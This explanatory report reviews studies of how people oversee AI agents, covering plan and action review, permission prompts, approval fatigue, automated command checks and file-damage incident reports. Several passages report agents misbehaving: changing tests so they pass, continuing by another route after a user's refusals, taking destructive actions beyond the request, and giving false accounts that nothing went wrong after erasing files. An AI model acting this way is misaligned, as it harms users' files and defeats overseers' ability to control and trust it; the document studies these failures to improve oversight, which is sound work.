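*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared two gates directly. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent to do six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a TV repair. The agent worked in a simulation, so no money moved. It first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action.

The participants worked in four groups of about 60. One group reviewed only the plan, and could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started. Another reviewed only the actions, and could approve each one, send it back with a comment or replace it. A third group reviewed both, and the fourth reviewed neither. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

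| Task | No review | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, wrong choice later) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Review made little difference on average, and none of the gaps in the bottom row was statistically significant. On individual tasks, where the check was placed mattered much more.

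In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also exchange 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both trades into one step, and since each step produced only one action, the agent missed a trade. People who reviewed only the actions never got a correct result, because they could change an action but not add one. People who could edit the plan could fix the problem by splitting the step, but only 10 to 13 percent of them ended up with both trades, even though a tutorial had explained the format.

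The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but when the agent later had to choose a suggested itinerary, it often picked one that didn't match the request. People who reviewed the plan couldn't have caught this because the agent hadn't made the choice yet. Reviewing the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent, but more than three quarters of those reviewers still ended up with a wrong result.

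The alarm plan was also correct, but people's edits to it lowered the agent's success rate from 95 percent to 75 percent. An editor who spoiled sound items at that rate in the worked example would do far more harm than good.

He and colleagues conclude that reviewing actions helps more consistently than reviewing plans. Their averages only weakly support this, because the group that reviewed only actions scored a point lower than the agent alone. The paper's best average, 58 percent for people who reviewed both, excludes cases in which editing the plan made it worse. Excluding them is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of action review, but an operator who introduces plan review will get those cases too.

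The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. Current agents would rarely fail to set an alarm. The rules were also stricter than most real ones, since participants could not return to the plan once the agent had started. The bonus for a correct result was only five pence. If better agents write more plans that are sound from the start, people who edit those plans will have fewer faults to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

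The way people treat a plausible plan may have changed less. Between 80 and 89 percent of participants who could not edit the currency plan said they trusted it to produce a correct result, though it never worked. "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)," one participant wrote. The plans were neat and covered most of the request, and finding the flaw in the currency plan took some understanding of how the agent turned steps into actions.

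Even when the agent started from a plan that the researchers had given top marks, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases, about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as a date or an amount. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch such an error. In most of the other failures, the agent didn't produce a usable action, which presumably happens much less often with current models.

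### Deciding before the agent starts

Plan review did better in a newer experiment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites, using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. This is consistent with the currency task if plan review works mainly by steering agents away from problematic actions. It would then help when people know what they want to rule out, but fail when they don't recognise a flaw they are shown.

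People also seem to prefer a few checks along the way to one at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants completed a task in 13.5 percent less time with intermediate checks, and 81 percent preferred them. Less work has to be redone when an error is found halfway through. The time saved doesn't show whether people caught more errors.

A person can decide even earlier, by setting standing rules before there is a plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

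One group approved or refused each action. For another, a language model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the last group wrote rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and viewing private information. For each category, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. The group helped by the model blocked 53.9 percent, and the group with rules blocked about 40 percent. The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

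The rule-writers approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that judged everything. The gap is partly due to the strictest rule-writers choosing "never" and so seeing fewer prompts. But the rule-writers' approval rate is still 58 percent if all the actions blocked by a "never" rule are counted as refusals. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already protected themselves.

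The model's results suggest that good screening is not enough. It passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants for review and spared them eight of the 18 prompts, but they still approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. About 86 percent of the first two groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people who judged every action blocked 68 percent. Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake, and they finished in about 11 minutes, too short to measure much fatigue. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment.

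### Checking a finished answer

People often leave an agent to work and come back to a finished answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can tell if that answer is right. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

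Participants in the first study supervised the agent live. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Participants could read a full record of what the agent had done, but many found it long and repetitive.

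The researchers then tried three ways of summarising that record. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken, a short text linked its claims to evidence, and a checklist compared the answer with the requirements of the task and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else.

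In the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could check answers on the web and had about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the original display (35 of 48 correct) and 77.1 percent with the new one (37 of 48).

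The gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting more correct answers. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, instead of 271. But those who missed one rated their confidence in their judgement higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. One possible cause is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, including some that it hadn't met. The experiment had 12 participants, so the size of both effects is very uncertain. If the effect on confidence is real, a tidier display could make people less likely to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

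### Defects that pass the tests

Unlike the people checking aquarium prices, programmers can run automatic tests to help them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks and a coding agent to write the code.

Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, a test failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

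Participants easily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made some check beyond the required tests. The problem was what they checked:

- In 23 cases they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
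- In 40 cases they looked into a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30 of those 35 cases they understood what the evidence meant, and in 26 they fixed the defect. They fixed two more in other ways.

One program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have expected a balance of zero, so the wrong total would have exposed it. The volunteer faces the same difficulty with the newsletter. Rereading the draft is a general check and may miss an error that a specific check, such as looking up the library vote in the minutes, could catch.

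Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had dealt with the defect. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had left the defect in place. The time they took was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so five more minutes of checking wouldn't necessarily have caught the defects they missed.

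More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the second half of the experiment. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but it fits the visual search experiments in which feedback helped people find rare targets. It is a reason to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

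A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the researchers call it suggestive.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic paid for the largest of these experiments, which had 1,053 participants, and it had an interest in the result. The company makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts for most subscribers. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

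A research vendor recruited professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate was below the 20 percent floor that Turan assumed for a tired reviewer. The decline looks like approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides independent support. It followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. But the drop in Anthropic's test could instead have occurred because the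 people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in its own test, and it published the results when announcing a new default that also lets its agents run longer without interruption. The announcement doesn't list the commands tested, and an automated check will score well on the kinds of command its designers had in mind. It also omits the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in this test, which matters because a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Some outside evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that built difficult test cases for the check. The check missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had used some of the cases to improve it.

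The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose files are on the machine has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to work on a stranger's project. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Although Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in everyday use, nearly all of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show whether users are more or less careful than the testers.

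These objections make the exact numbers doubtful, but the ranking is harder to reverse. Real stakes would have to raise the testers' detection rate more than sixfold to match the automated check.

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, because they refused only six of the 116 that the automated check missed. If they had been as likely to refuse those as any others, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, and this overlap makes a second reader less valuable.

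Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its test if the review is a deliberate look at one important change, since most of the testers' clicks did not involve that kind of review.

### Why the detection rates differ

| Experiment | What people judged | How common the faults were | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
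| Yan | Each action of a simulated assistant | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Finished answers | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed its tests | A silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
| He and colleagues | The currency plan, without being able to edit it | Half of the plans | 11–20% |
| Anthropic | Commands during coding work | One per session | 14% |

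Anthropic's testers saw the rarest faults and caught a far smaller share of them than people did in the first three experiments in the table, as we would expect from the visual search experiments. If rarity also lowers detection rates for people who oversee agents, most of these rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, where far fewer than half of an agent's outputs should be wrong. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much rarity matters by itself. Yan's participants caught a slightly larger share of faults than Grunde-McLaughlin's, although they saw faults less often, and few people distrusted the currency plan, although half of the plans they saw were faulty.

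The participants' tasks also differed between studies. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they read a plain description of each action. Anthropic's testers were doing other work at the same time and had to interpret a command. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment judged code but not the agent's permission requests, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent proposes.

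The worked example assumed that the volunteer catches half of the generation errors in finished items. This is a fair guess for someone who sits down to check, since reviewers caught 54 percent of errors in the study of finished answers and 39 percent in the study of code. It would be far too high for someone who clicks through prompts, where the catch rate was 14 percent. At that rate, output review removes fewer errors than vetting sources does, because the two are equal only when reviewers catch roughly 24 percent.

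### When a person lowers the accuracy

Detection rates don't count the good work that reviewers reject or spoil. A broader measure compares the performance of a person and an AI system working as a team with that of the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured all three.

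On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as someone who approves an agent's work does.

The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and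 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, the reporter in Bergen would probably improve the summary of her own story, while a volunteer who has never read a budget paper might make the newsletter's budget item worse by rewriting it.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots and agents. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

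The update itself came from an automated pipeline, in which AI agents searched for the papers, screened them, extracted the numbers and calculated the results under criteria the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent from a different family of models audited a larger sample and mostly agreed with the first, though the researchers warn that models from different families can still make similar mistakes. The update's agreement with the 2024 result, which people produced by hand, is therefore reassuring.

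Neither analysis directly tests oversight. The experiments mostly measured average performance, which counts trivial and disastrous errors equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers an agent's average accuracy could still be worth having if she stops a payment that would empty the account.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. For the newsletter, a program might compare every figure with the budget papers while the volunteer decides whether the agent has left out an important decision. The evidence for this division of work is still limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the first analysis assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain was too small and uncertain to rule out chance. The newer result is a correlation across very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues want controlled experiments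 before anyone relies on it.

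## How people oversee agents in everyday use

A developer who works with an agent every day may answer thousands of permission prompts, with her own files at risk and a deadline to meet. People in experiments know they are being studied, and most finish within an hour or so. The evidence on everyday use comes from company records, interviews, surveys and public reports of damage, and nearly all of it concerns software developers.

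### Plans and single requests

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users refused 7 percent of permission requests.

By June, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

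The gap between 39 percent for plans and 3 percent for single steps suggests that people think harder about plans, but a plan also contains more to object to. If each step independently had a 3 percent chance of drawing an objection, users would reject a 16-step plan about 39 percent of the time. Many plans are shorter than that, so people probably do give them more thought, though less than the thirteenfold gap would suggest.

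People may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different software library or a simpler design. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, plan review mostly saves them from work they didn't want.

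Most single requests are harmless, so the low refusal rate for them doesn't prove that users are careless. To compare the review of single requests with the review of plans, Anthropic would need to know how many rejected plans would have done damage and how many harmful requests users approved.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic did look for harm in a smaller set of sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the accounts involved had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

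Harm at that level or above, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under the automated check. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This agrees with the company's experiment on 1,053 testers, but it is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. The automated check was still optional, and users who turned it on may have done safer work or been more careful in other ways.

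The flagging is a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatically checked ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. That could happen if, for example, the systems often flagged sessions in which the automated check had just blocked something. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to tell.

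It is also unclear how often a person saw the harmful action before it happened. Under manual approval, a user's broad rules let commands run without a prompt, while the automated check ignores those rules. Some of the difference may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed in manual mode. That would still be a good reason to use the check, but the difference would then be little evidence about people who read their prompts.

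The check did worse in a test described in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the version of the check it had then let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

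A person reviewing an agent's actions has an advantage over an automated check because she knows what she meant by her instructions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### How developers divide the work

Company records don't show what users were thinking or what they did between prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about both in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft.

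The developers began overseeing the agent before they gave it a task. Some kept a file of standing instructions about the project, or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. They then worked out a plan with the agent and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the core of the code by hand when the agent's plans repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

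The users rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked mostly glanced at it. An unusually long session often alerted them to a problem, and stopping the agent and starting again could then work better than trying to redirect it. They put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code. This could be frustrating, because each fix might have changed something else, so they had to read everything again.

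In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions a year later. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Stage | Dhanorkar and colleagues, 17 interviews in 2025 | Salerno and colleagues, survey of 107 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Everyone saw a need for limits, but some kept the defaults | 50% set limits in advance |
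| During the work | Rarely watched | 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary |
| Afterwards | The kind of oversight they discussed most | 52% check the result at the end |

The studies seem to disagree about live supervision. This may be partly because developers in 2025 gave their agents small tasks, which finished before there was much to watch. The questions also differed, and it is easier to tick a box saying that you interrupt an agent when necessary than to describe doing it. In the same survey, 40 percent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, so some people must interrupt agents on some jobs and mostly leave them alone on others.

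### Shortcuts

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed couldn't read everything their agents produced, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed it.

The first was to judge the work by the plan, which Mitchell and colleagues cited as a warning. The second was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was right, which for the newsletter would be like trusting a draft because all its links work. One developer argued that if people wrote good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But tests may miss a defect, as they did in the experiment on silent defects. An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test, as public reports describe.

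The third shortcut was to skim. One developer compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them and was satisfied if they matched. This check can reveal an accidental change, but not a mistake in the explanation.

Finally, developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, though models often make the same mistakes.

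Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary when there is more material than anyone can read. That is fair to the developers, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Relying on tests makes sense if a person has written or checked them and the agent can't alter them. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to justify, because people then check least when they are least able to notice a mistake.

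### Reading the prompts

Developers take similar shortcuts with permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Developers probably overstated their care in these answers. Elsewhere in the survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading the requests carefully.

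Respondents didn't treat all requests alike. Seventy-seven percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than change them, but 62 percent would never give it access to sensitive data. If people follow these rules in practice, their attention is much more selective than the average refusal rate suggests. Deadlines can override the rules, though. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

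One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between "don't do it this way" and "don't do this at all". If the volunteer refuses to let the newsletter agent upload the subscriber list to one mailing service, she presumably doesn't want it to upload the list to another.

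Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still be less careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67 percent among other developers, and the difference could easily be chance. Only 20 percent of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

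Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. The survey can't show what caused the difference, and approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable.

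Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which a permission prompt often doesn't.

### Prompts that hid the damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means running an agent with every approval prompt switched off.) In 158 of the reports, someone had been harmed. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and the rest described weaknesses that hadn't yet been shown to harm anyone.

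Most of the reports had several causes. Failures in the harness contributed to 218, and the model contributed to 168, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction. User review played a part in 105, or 36 percent, more often because nobody checked the agent's actions than because someone checked them and missed the danger. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge. Some reports involved both.

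The second problem is harder for a user to fix, because the user needs to judge a command's effects but the prompt shows only the command. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On the command line, that character stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder. A person who read that command carefully might still have approved it.

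Software that screens commands can make the same mistake. It may block the usual command for deleting a file but allow a short Python program that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the software should check the effect, such as which files will change, regardless of the command used. In the newsletter example, the volunteer would understand what she is approving if the prompt read "Email 3,000 people; this cannot be undone" instead of giving only the name of a script, "weekly".

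Users can't count on the agent to report the damage either. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. In one case, the agent erased a file and immediately afterward reported that there had been no problems. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports that recorded when they noticed it. The true share is probably lower, because people can only report damage they have discovered.

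Like the newsroom cases, these reports can't show how often agents damage files, or how often a user stopped them in time.

### What undo can repair

A missed error matters more when no one can reverse it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how repairable the damage was, 31 percent of it was easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent was at least partly permanent. Permanent damage is probably overrepresented, because people are more likely to complain about a lost thesis than about a file they restored in a minute.

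Restoring a file from a backup or saved version is the agent equivalent of a newspaper correction, but it works much better because the restored file is exactly what it was before. Someone still has to notice that the file needs restoring, and a saved copy has to exist. Developers often rely on Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, and 42 percent of the reports of harm involved some damage there. An agent can also delete Git's own records.

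Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to close these gaps. The agent appears to change the real files, but its changes go into a separate store. The system takes a snapshot after each command, which lets the agent see what the command did and return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the accumulated changes and decides whether to apply them; the agent can't apply them itself.

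Holding changes back like this delays release, so in this report's terms the user is editing rather than correcting. She also makes one decision about visible results instead of dozens about commands. The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but they were still held back when the user came to review them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it and needed less input from the user.

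A user would have had the chance to reject those three changes, but the results don't show whether she would have recognised them. People may skim a long list of changes just as they skim a long series of prompts. The eight recoveries are still valuable because they required no human attention.

None of this helps once the effects have spread beyond the computer. Leaks made up 17 percent of the harmful operations in the reports. Changing a leaked password can prevent further use of it, but can't take back information that someone has already obtained with it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, and its prompt names the file.

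Emails and payments need a similar check before they go out. Holding each one for an hour lets a person cancel it, but only if she looks during that hour.

Developers already consider whether an action can be reversed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend telling users in the prompt whether and how they can reverse the action. That would be a simple improvement, provided the information is right. Users who are wrongly told that they can undo an action may approve something they would otherwise have refused.

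### Whether oversight wears away the skill it needs

Better prompts and backups depend on the reviewer still being able to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that this ability declines with use.

Bainbridge's irony of automation is that operators lose skill as a system does more by itself. A better agent also fails less often, so its supervisor has fewer occasions to step in, and the failures that remain are likely to be unusual ones that demand the most skill.

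They add that poor oversight could make later systems worse, because developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries, making it even easier to approve without thinking. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about tools that learn a user's preferences from her past decisions. If she approved a hundred requests because she was tired, the tool may learn to stop asking for her approval.

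The evidence for each step varies. The interviews support the idea that people lose touch with work they no longer do. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a long time in code the agent had written. That shows unfamiliarity with one program rather than a general loss of skill, and people have always found other people's code harder to read. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skills and critical thinking among people who use AI, but they describe some of this evidence as early, and much of it concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to spend a year or more measuring how many planted errors people catch when they oversee agents. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

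*From Delegation to Action Approval* considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works through a long plan. The difference is real, but people can also adapt by changing what they supervise. Earlier research by Anthropic, which the paper cites, found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing routine approvals with interventions when something looks wrong.

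This suggests asking people for fewer decisions and saving their attention for the risky ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since their remedies include reviewing related changes in a batch and requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue. If the screening is good, a larger share of the remaining requests will also deserve refusal, which should help reviewers catch them because people miss more faults when faults are rare.

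But making fewer decisions could leave a reviewer with even less practice. A manager who approves three large payments a month may read each one attentively and still not know what a normal invoice from the supplier looks like. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations test reviewers with planted errors. They warn that employers could misuse these tests to rate staff, which would give reviewers a reason to flag everything.

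The volunteer might practice by writing one issue in ten herself from the council papers. She has only an hour a week, so that issue would have to be much shorter, but she would learn again what the agent usually leaves out.
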